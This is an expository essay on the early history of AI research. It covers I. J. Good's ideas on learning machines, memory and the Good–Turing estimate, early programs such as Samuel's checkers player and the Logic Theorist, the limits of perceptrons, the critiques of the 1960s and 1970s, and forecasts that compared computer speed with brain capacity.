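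Turing and Good disagreed about how hard it would be to build the child machine. Turing hoped that a child's brain had little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that something like it would be easy to program. Good thought that a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds was more remarkable than anything that came later in its intellectual development. If so, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. In 1962 he had placed the main difficulty even earlier, at the level of a lizard. If Good was right, researchers could spend decades building the child machine before they could begin to educate it.

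Good also wanted the machine to learn when no teacher was present. In his 1958 lecture he suggested that it could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, much as a child enjoys understanding something. The machine would then need a way to tell whether the new classification was better. A note to the 1962 essay proposes checking whether the things in each class also resemble each other in ways the machine did not use to sort them. If it sorts animals by shape and then finds that those in each group make similar sounds, it has probably found real kinds of animal. It should then reinforce the procedure and start using sound too, with a small weight at first.

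### Recall as a search through a library

Good estimated that a person can learn at most about ten million statements in a lifetime, which a computer of the time could already store without much difficulty. He was more impressed by how human memory finds the right statement, which he compared to a library search. A reader supplies several index terms, and the system lists documents in order of probability, perhaps stopping after ten or when their combined probability passes 95 per cent. Someone trying to remember a name uses clues in a similar way.

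If $D$ is a document or a memory and $W_1, \dots, W_m$ are the clues, then

$$\log P(D \mid W_1, \dots, W_m) = \log P(D) + I(D:W_1) + \dots + I(D:W_m)$$

Here $I(D:W)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which the clue $W$ multiplies the probability of $D$. The formula is Bayes' theorem written in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose a memory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is $-10$ in logarithms to base 2. Three clues that multiply the probability by 16, 8 and 4 add 4, 3 and 2 to the logarithm, bringing it to $-1$, which is a probability of one half.

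This simple sum is correct only if the clues are independent. "Ferry" and "boat" give much the same information, so adding both scores counts some of it twice. An exact formula needs corrections for every pair of clues, every group of three and so on, and the number of corrections soon becomes unmanageable. The simplest perceptrons also only add up weighted evidence, and critics later proved that they cannot make some distinctions.

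Good suggested that the brain stores these corrections in subassemblies that belong to three or more assemblies at once. If each assembly takes up a thirtieth of the cortex, then $q$ unrelated assemblies have about $(1/30)^q$ of it in common. Once $q$ passes six and a half, that is less than one cell out of five billion. So the brain could handle interactions among about six or seven things, which seemed enough to him, since statisticians usually ignore complicated interactions. The calculation depends on the guess that each assembly takes up a thirtieth of the cortex.

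Good had two reasons for thinking that the brain searches many memories at the same time. First, nerve signals travel much too slowly for it to check them mainly one by one. Second, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of word frequencies requires the effort of finding the $r$th most common word to grow like $\log r$. The 1,000th word would then take only three times as much effort as the 10th, whereas going down a list would take a hundred times as much. The argument from speed is stronger, because the effort of searching a well-organised index one step at a time can also grow logarithmically, which makes the word frequencies weak evidence for simultaneous search.

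### Meaning as a way to save storage

People often remember what a passage meant long after they have forgotten its wording. Good explained this as a way of saving space in memory. The exact sound of a word depends on the speaker, but the listener stores only the word. He thought that whole sentences are reduced in a similar way, and that their meaning is what remains after the last reduction.

To show how much this could save, he supposed that each proposition has a hundred different wordings and that the brain associates $N$ pairs of propositions. A brain that stored wordings would need a hundred entries for each proposition and $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ links for each associated pair. That makes $10{,}000N$ links in total, compared with $N$ for a brain that stored meanings. The figure of a hundred was a pure guess, but even with three wordings per proposition, storing meanings would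 cut the number of links by a factor of nine. An ultraintelligent machine would have the same reason to store meanings.

Good also tried to define meaning in terms of what happens in the network. Let $T$ be a statement, $Q$ the sequence of assemblies that have just been active, $G$ the person's general frame of mind, and $A$ an assembly that might come next. His first approximation to the meaning of $T$ is the set of values of

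$$\log \frac{P(A \mid Q, G, T)}{P(A \mid Q, G, \text{not } T)}$$

for every possible $A$, $Q$ and $G$. In words, the formula compares how likely each next thought is if a trusted person says that $T$ is true with how likely it is if that person says that $T$ is false. Suppose that $T$ is "the last ferry has gone". A traveller who hears this might think next of a hotel with probability 0.2, but only with probability 0.025 on hearing that it has not gone. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. For the opposite statement the value is $-3$, as it should be, and a thought that $T$ doesn't affect scores zero.

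Good used a comparison between hearing $T$ and hearing nothing for the "effectiveness" of a statement. This comparison doesn't work for meaning, because a traveller who already knew that the ferry had gone would hardly change his thoughts, and by that measure the sentence would be almost meaningless to him.

An obvious weakness of the definition is that its formula counts every private association a sentence sets off. To isolate literal meaning, Good proposed considering only "literal-minded" men and robots, but we can't identify literal-minded people without already having some idea of what sentences literally mean. And no one could measure these probabilities for every possible thought, so the formula gives an engineer little to build from.

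Good believed that a neural network could learn meanings through reward and punishment, as a child does, before anyone had solved the philosophical problems about meaning. His subassembly theory was meant to make this plausible, and he described its support as "intuitive". As an alternative, he considered a "canonical language" in which every statement has one standard form, but he suspected that designing one might be logically impossible or might itself require an ultraintelligent machine.

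### Estimating the chance of something new

The recall formula requires a probability for every pair of associated words, and 30,000 words form 450 million pairs. No practical sample of language is large enough to estimate them all by counting. Most pairs will not occur in the sample, and a simple count gives each of these a probability of zero, though many are possible. Good thought this problem mattered for intelligence in general, because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

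He had already published a partial solution. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives what statisticians now call the Good–Turing estimate, and gives Turing most of the credit because he had suggested the main formula several years earlier. Suppose that a sample contains $N$ items, and that $n_r$ different types of item each occur exactly $r$ times. The chance that the next item is of a type not yet seen is about

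$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

There is a simple way to see why. Take each item out of the sample in turn and ask whether its type appears among the remaining items. It fails to appear only if the type occurred once, and this happens for $n_1$ of the $N$ items. The same reasoning gives a corrected count $r^*$ for a type that has occurred $r$ times:

$$r^* = (r+1)\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

One of Good's examples is a sample of 8,045 nouns from Macaulay's essay on Bacon. In this sample, 990 nouns occur once and 367 occur twice. The chance that the next noun will be one not yet seen is therefore about $990/8{,}045$, or 12.3 per cent. A noun that has occurred once gets a corrected count of $2 \times 367/990 = 0.74$, so its estimated probability is $0.74/8{,}045$ rather than $1/8{,}045$. Simple counting would have given unseen nouns zero probability and so overestimated the combined probability of the nouns already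 seen.

The formula is unreliable when few nouns share a frequency. In the same sample, 31 nouns occur eight times, 34 occur nine times and 17 occur ten times. The formula gives a corrected count of 9.9 for a noun seen eight times but only 5 for one seen nine times. Good avoided such results by first drawing a smooth curve through the values of $n_r$, which changes the two counts to 7.3 and 8.2. He also applied the method to chess. Among 385 games published in 1951, 126 had an opening that occurred only once, so a player who learned every opening in the sample could expect to recognise the opening in about 67 per cent of future games.

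The estimate gives the total probability of all unseen types but not their number, which is much harder to know. Efron and Thisted (1976) built on Good's paper to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond the 31,534 different words in his known works.

The method later became useful in programs that predict words. An $n$-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from one or more preceding words, by counting how often each sequence occurs in a collection of text. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, so almost all of them have a count of zero. Using those zeros as probabilities would make any sentence with a new sequence impossible. The Good–Turing estimate lowers the counts of the sequences that did occur and reserves the freed probability for those that did not. Some versions needed a lot of computation, but Gale and Sampson,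 in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, offered a simpler one that did well on a variety of language data. They also warned that the usual shortcuts, such as adding a small number to every count, can be "wildly inaccurate".

The estimate doesn't show how to divide the reserved probability among the unseen sequences. If neither "ferry fare" nor "ferry of" has occurred, a model that shares the probability equally treats them as equally likely. Later $n$-gram models improved on this by using the frequencies of shorter sequences. Good had suggested using similar words instead. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never seen the two together, because "bus" goes with "fare" and ferries are like buses. He hoped a network would find groups of related words by itself, and he thought getting it to do so was one of the most vital problems in the design. Neural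 networks, which can learn such similarities, have since largely replaced $n$-gram models.

### What he did not know

Good admitted that nobody knew how many units or connections an intelligent network needed, or which features of the brain mattered. He thought a well-designed machine of $10^9$ components might do as well as a carelessly designed one of $10^{13}$. One experiment he had in mind was an artificial network of 50 × 10,000 × 10,000 units, about as many as there are cells in the cortex, though researchers would begin with something much smaller.

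R. A. Fairthorne, who worked on document retrieval, had warned Good privately that experiments with artificial neural networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. He compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. A small model of a bridge can stand when the full-sized bridge would collapse, because weight increases faster than strength as a structure gets bigger. Similarly, a small network might fail at something a large one could do, or work well with a design that fails at a larger scale. So the poor results of the 1950s were weak evidence against Good's machine, but he couldn't cite small successes in its favour either. Good hoped that theory would show how to scale the results up, but no such theory existed.

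In 1962 Good's fallback was that machines would produce uninspired translation and poetry if their intelligence had a ceiling. This fits awkwardly with his claim in the same essay that nearly perfect translation would require a deep analysis of meaning. A machine capable of that analysis would already have solved much of what he thought was hard about language. In 1965 he expected the ultraintelligent machine to translate too, and perhaps to write "fine prose and poetry at high speed". Machines below and above the ceiling would therefore do many of the same things, and an observer trying to tell them apart would have to judge how good the poems were, as readers of today's language models still do.

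## Early programs as evidence, and the limits found later

By 1965 computers had played checkers, proved theorems and told simple patterns apart. People at computing symposia often said that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that this saying was becoming less convincing now that programs could play checkers and prove elementary theorems. He admitted that none of them had produced much original thought, but he expected work on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years and could not easily see where it would level off.

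### Samuel's checkers program

The best evidence that a machine could learn came from Arthur Samuel of IBM, who worked on checkers in his spare time. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes a program of about 6,800 instructions that took roughly 30 seconds over each move. It usually looked at least three plies ahead (a ply is one player's turn) and up to 20 when captures were possible. It then gave each position it reached a score:

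$$\text{score} = \text{piece advantage} + c_1t_1 + c_2t_2 + \dots + c_{16}t_{16}$$

Each $t$ measures a feature of the board, and each $c$ is that feature's weight. The computer worked backwards from these scores to the current position, assuming that the opponent would always pick the move that was worst for the machine.

Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the first, the computer stored positions together with their scores. When a three-ply search ended at a position whose stored score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program gained the benefit of looking six plies ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it became a "rather better-than-average novice". It opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a real improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions.

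In the second method the computer adjusted the weights. If the formula gave a position a score of 2, but the score rose to 6 once the machine had moved and looked further ahead, the first score was probably too low, so the features that counted in the machine's favour deserved more weight. Nobody had to tell the machine which moves were good. In an early test it played 28 games against a version of itself, and some fairly good amateurs who tried it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel concluded that 8 to 10 hours of play could make a program better at checkers than the person who wrote it.

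This was a good answer to the old saying about programmers, but people had still done much of the work. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, from which the program chose 16, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. After those 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel also distinguished his method from neural networks. Another researcher had compared the digital computer to a flatworm's nervous system, and Samuel thought the random networks of the 1950s fell short of even a flatworm. He thought networks should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off.

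Samuel's checkers program soon gained a stronger reputation than its play justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's leading players. According to Jonathan Schaeffer's account, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. He lost the 1962 game through an elementary blunder, then missed a chance to draw when the program also blundered. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, note that the historical record nevertheless treats the 1962 win as having solved the game.

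### Theorems and shapes

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in symbolic logic. According to Popular Science, it was the only working program presented at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where artificial intelligence began as a field. The program started with the theorem it had to prove and looked for an axiom or earlier theorem from which that theorem would follow in one step. If the step depended on something not yet proved, the program tried to prove that next. It used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose what to try, because trying everything would have taken too long.

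The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* adds that it found a new and better proof of one of them. But heuristics weren't the best method for this kind of logic. A few years later, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that followed a systematic procedure and proved over 200 of the book's theorems within minutes.

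Good's favourite example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. For a triangle with top $O$ and base $AB$, where $OA = OB$, the proof compares triangle $AOB$ with triangle $BOA$, which is the same triangle read in the opposite direction. $OA$ equals $OB$, $OB$ equals $OA$, and the angle at $O$ equals itself, so the two triangles are congruent and the angle at $A$ equals the angle at $B$. This proof doesn't need the extra line usually drawn in the schoolbook version.

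Good credited the proof to a program but did not say which. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which had some 20,000 instructions and ran on an IBM 704, proved its first theorem in 1959 and went on to solve many school examination problems. But a list of Marvin Minsky's papers at MIT describes a "hand-simulated geometry machine" of 1956 that had already proved the isosceles theorem. "Hand-simulated" means that Minsky followed the program's rules on paper. The proof Good admired may have come from this exercise rather than from a computer. It also wasn't new. The Math Page's *Proposition 5* attributes a clever proof of the theorem to Pappus of Alexandria, and historians usually credit him with this one. Minsky's rules could still have produced the proof without his having thought of it, which is what mattered to Good. But finding it takes little searching, because a figure with only one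 triangle has very few pairs to compare.

In July 1958, the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron to reporters, using a version that ran on an IBM 704. After about 50 trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, though the demonstration did not establish that it could do any of these things.

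### What Simon and Minsky predicted

Simon made the best-known predictions in a speech to operations researchers on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, is the published version, and they wrote it together. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include the evidence they gave. Besides the Logic Theorist and a decent checkers program, they mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. Simon warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". He then predicted that within ten years:

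1. a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The chess prediction was about thirty years too early. The second is harder to date because people disagree about which theorems are important, but a reasonable candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. Critics disagree about whether the third came true. The fourth had still not come true after sixty years. Simon also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date.

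Not everyone was impressed at the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who laughed at the chess prediction because he had read about the program behind it and "knew too much about chess". Howard Campaigne, an analyst at the US National Security Agency, argued in a paper that Ptak quotes that a machine champion would show little, since a cyclist could win an Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles. He still wanted people to build a thinking machine, which he considered a matter of self-respect.

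Simon also wrote that "within twenty years" machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. Writers often date this to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This doesn't seem to weaken the prediction much, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon still claimed that machines would be technically capable of all work, and he was wrong.

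In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Read literally, both predictions had failed by the time he died in 2016.

The quotation behind the most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser points out that the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerates what Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could do. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many quotations in the article were imaginary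 or out of context. We only have Minsky's word for what he did say, but his 1967 text is better evidence of his opinion, and it gave a much longer forecast of a generation.

### How a search tree outgrows a computer

Samuel and Simon already knew about one limit when they wrote their programs. If each player has $b$ possible moves at every turn, then looking $d$ plies ahead produces

$$b^d$$

lines of play. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which already gives 400. Theo Pavlidis' *The Game of Chess* assumes at least 100 possibilities for each later pair of turns, or about 10 per ply. Over 30 pairs of turns this gives

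$$100^{30} = 10^{60}$$

A computer that examined a billion billion lines every second would need $10^{42}$ seconds, or about $3 \times 10^{34}$ years. If each ply offers ten moves, a computer a million times faster can look only six plies further in the same time. Samuel made a similar calculation for checkers, with $10^{40}$ choices. Exploring them all at three choices per billionth of a second would take $10^{21}$ centuries.

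Programmers found several ways to reduce the work. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so checkers has far fewer positions, about $5 \times 10^{20}$, than paths through the game. In April 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, after dozens of computers had worked on it almost continuously since 1989.

Another method, alpha-beta pruning, skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of 0. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that would leave it with $-3$. It can drop the second move without checking other replies, because the opponent can already make it worse than the first. If the program examines the best moves first, pruning roughly halves the exponent, reducing $10^{60}$ to $10^{30}$ in the chess example, but the tree is still too large to search completely.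 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, made full use of the method and still reported that his program could not outplay masters.

A program that cannot search the whole tree of moves can search a small part of it, relying on good judgement about which moves to consider and how to score the positions. Simon called this heuristic problem solving. A learning machine can improve that judgement, as Samuel's program did a little and AlphaGo did decades later. The growth of the tree therefore limits exhaustive search but not learning machines. In 1957 nobody knew how well heuristics would work on problems larger than the first 52 theorems of *Principia*.

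### Translation and common knowledge

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" must mean a playpen here, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. The grammar is the same for both meanings, so a program also needs information about the rough sizes of these objects to choose between them. Other sentences require other facts, and Bar-Hillel saw no limit to their number. A translating machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which he thought too far-fetched to discuss.

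Good and the mathematician Claude Shannon accepted much of this. Good also tied nearly perfect translation to an analysis of meaning, and he thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if such translation became possible. Shannon wrote in 1963 that a first-rate translation program would need "some primitive notion" of what it was translating, and that this might take some time and significant innovation.

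Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world. But when he concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, he also assumed that people would have to write down that knowledge and the rules for using it. Neural networks trained on very large amounts of text later picked up much of this knowledge without anyone entering it fact by fact. In 1960, no one had the text in machine-readable form, a computer that could process it, or a good way to train such a network.

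In a 1966 report, ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, compared machine translation with human translators and found the humans faster, more accurate and cheaper. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. The committee's evidence supported a judgement about the systems of the time and the years just ahead, but didn't show that machines could never translate well.

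### Dreyfus on intelligence without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same course: quick early success on simple tasks, then much slower progress. He compared the claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and says he is now closer to the moon. He thought progress slowed because people don't solve such problems by applying explicit rules to lists of separate facts. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks important before counting out any moves. A listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence, usually without noticing the other meanings. On this view, these skills don't consist of rules, so adding more rules won't reproduce them.

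Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's original critique and found its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered it, and often misrepresented it when they did. He admits that he might not have been persuaded at the time, partly because Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the ways then current. Today's neural networks run on digital computers, so these claims were much too broad if taken literally.

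Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program from MIT beat him. Later programs beat even the best human players, mostly through fast search rather than by noticing what mattered, as a human player does. Some early researchers had believed that building a great chess player would require capturing the core of human intelligence. They were wrong, but Dreyfus was right to doubt that success in one task would lead to general intelligence.

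### What a single layer cannot compute

Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that simple perceptrons cannot make certain distinctions. The usual example is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and gives 0 otherwise. Suppose that a single unit answers 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is greater than some threshold $t$, and 0 when it is not. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

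| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 \le t$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 > t$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 > t$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le t$ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t \ge t$, so $w_1 + w_2 > t$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more training can't help.

Adding a feature for the combination of both inputs solves the problem, since

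$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

gives the right answer in all four cases. Samuel had met the same limit in checkers ten years earlier. His scoring formula just added up features, so he introduced some that depended on two simpler ones together. Covering every pair of his 27 simple features would have taken 1,404 extra terms, and he could use only a small fraction of them at a time.

Rosenblatt's perceptron could also compute exclusive-or for two inputs if one of its association units turned on only when both inputs were on. Minsky and Papert's more important results are about what happens as the picture grows. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs, at least one association unit must be connected to every point. If each unit is connected to only a fixed number of points, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is in one piece for pictures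 of every size. A design could therefore work on a tiny grid and fail on a large one, as Fairthorne had warned Good.

The theorems don't apply to networks with more layers of adjustable units. Exclusive-or needs only two units in the middle. One turns on if at least one input is on, and the other only if both are. The output unit turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of switches could compute any such logical function, but they didn't have a good way to train the middle units. Minsky and Papert suspected that work on more layers would be "sterile", which they presented as an intuitive judgement. According to Russell and Norvig, funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

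Training the middle units is difficult because a switch is either on or off. A slight change to a weight usually makes no difference to the answer, so the computer can't tell which direction would be an improvement. Backpropagation solves this by using units whose output changes smoothly. Take a chain of just two units, where the middle unit gives $h = f(wx)$ and the output is $y = f(vh)$. The effect on $y$ of a small change in $w$ is

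$$\frac{dy}{dw} = f'(vh) \times v \times f'(wx) \times x$$

Here $f'$ is the slope of $f$. The computer has the values of all four factors, so it can work out whether to raise or lower $w$. If $f$ is a switch, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the formula can't show which way to change $w$. Paul Werbos described the method for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They showed it working on exclusive-or, among other problems. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and how useful it could be became clear only with much larger networks and faster computers.

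### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the Science Research Council, which funded much of it in Britain. He concluded that the field had not produced the major results its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. A program could plan the movements of a few toy blocks, but the same method was useless in an ordinary room because the objects there allowed too many possible plans. He thought programs succeeded mostly to the extent that people had put knowledge of a particular subject into them.

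The report described a real weakness in the programs of the day, though it contained no new experiment or theorem. According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, Britain then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. In the following decade, programs built on specialist knowledge became commercially useful. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. Such programs learned little, so their success does not show whether a general learning machine was possible.

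### Whether the researchers ignored evidence

Most of these criticisms came after Simon's 1957 speech, so they are weak grounds for accusing Simon and Minsky of ignoring the evidence. Simon knew how quickly search trees grow, and the Logic Theorist was an attempt to deal with that growth. Nobody had tried its heuristics on harder problems, so he couldn't know whether they would keep working, and he had no evidence that they would. A few successes on small problems were compatible with human-level AI in ten years or in a hundred, so the mistake was giving a date.

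The excuse is weaker for later predictions. At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy, who had helped organise the Dartmouth meeting, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's picture of computers was "almost completely false". Minsky said it was still possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

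Shannon, who was on the same panel, was also more cautious. He agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, if the brain is a machine. But the imitation might be very slow, and someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Shannon and Pierce had seen much the same programs as Minsky, so the evidence available in the early 1960s allowed a more careful forecast. When Minsky made his "generation" forecast in 1967, he could also have read Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and the ALPAC report.

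Minsky and Simon may not have been typical. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications give no forecast, and that sceptics may have had less reason to publish one. Even Shannon was only partly right about the methods. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but by the mid-1970s most researchers had found it much harder than they had hoped. He correctly expected nothing spectacular from neural networks in the same period. But the largest network anyone had simulated had at most a few thousand cells, while he put the number in a human brain at about ten billion, so no experiment of the time could show what a network anywhere near that size would learn.

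## Dates drawn from comparing computers with brains

Even without knowing what a brain-sized network would learn, people could ask when someone would be able to build one. The usual method is to estimate how much computing a brain does, extend the trend in computer speed, and find the year when computers would match it. Grace (2015), of the research group AI Impacts, also includes the price of hardware and how much anyone is likely to pay for it.

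Suppose that the best computer within the budget does $C$ operations a second and the brain does $B$. If the speed that the budget can buy doubles every $T$ years, the wait in years is

$$T \log_2 \frac{B}{C}$$

If the brain is 1,000 times as fast as the computer, the computer needs about ten doublings in speed to match it, which takes ten years if speed doubles every year. Underestimating the brain's speed, $B$, by a factor of ten leaves out only 3.3 doublings, which makes the predicted date three to five years too early at the doubling rates people assumed in the 1990s.

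### Good's neurons and Good's dates

In 1965 Good put the human cortex at about five billion nerve cells, each with thousands of synapses, the junctions through which cells signal to one another. The real number is about three times as high, and Muehlhauser gives 86 billion for the whole brain. A nerve cell needs about a millisecond to recover after firing, so it can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which would make their components a million times faster. (Processors actually reached that rate around 2000.)

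A component that fast could in principle do the work of a million nerve cells, one after another. But five billion cells firing 1,000 times a second would produce $5 \times 10^{12}$ pulses a second, and a computer that handled a billion pulses a second one at a time would be 5,000 times too slow. Good therefore thought that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many components working at once. He wasn't certain, because much of the brain's activity may guard against unreliable cells, which reliable components wouldn't need to do.

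He was right about parallel processing. Processors stopped getting much faster at single operations in the mid-2000s, and most later gains came from doing more operations at once.

Good's 1965 price of $100 billion for simulating a whole brain was a big increase. In 1962 he had guessed $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars, which is between $50 million and $5 billion, and even that seemed high to him because of the speed of future components. He attached dates to the project four times:

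| Year | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A "really useful" artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1988) |
| 1962 | A machine that designs a better one, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

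The first date was conditional on people building the brain within a hundred years, which Good thought was "odds on". The last date comes from Muehlhauser's quotation of the 1970 paper. The paper's abstract gives only Good's expectation that the machine would be built "within a few decades".

None of these dates follows from the neuron figures, because Good didn't use a growth rate. In 1958 he weighed the brain's huge number of cells against fast, cheap components and the wastefulness of evolution, and then guessed. His 1965 paper partly explains the later dates. He now expected people and computers working closely together to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants, so the machine itself could hardly arrive in 1978. Between 1958 and 1970, he moved his central date sixteen years later. The latest year in his 1970 range, 2004, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

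### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power and a growth rate for computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the mainframe he used in the early 1970s was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy asked in 1977 for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and expected the work to take between five and 500 years.

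Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{12}$ switching operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but nobody funded one. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

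He then looked for a part of the brain whose job programmers already knew how to do, and chose the retina. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that it makes a million detections of edges or motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

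instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ for the whole brain.

The retinal figure is based on real programs, but the estimate for the whole brain depends heavily on how one scales it up. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec scaled by the number of nerve cells and got $10^{13}$. He later switched to volume because cells elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger. With the cell counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, scaling by cell count would give only $10^{12}$. He also thought the retina covered less than a square centimetre. It covers about eleven, and correcting this would reduce the estimate based on volume at least tenfold.

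Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips matched a general-purpose computer running at $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. The figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a different fraction would have supported a different estimate. A later calculation provided a better check. It applied a similar method to early auditory processing and, as Bostrom reported in 2005, also gave about $10^{14}$.

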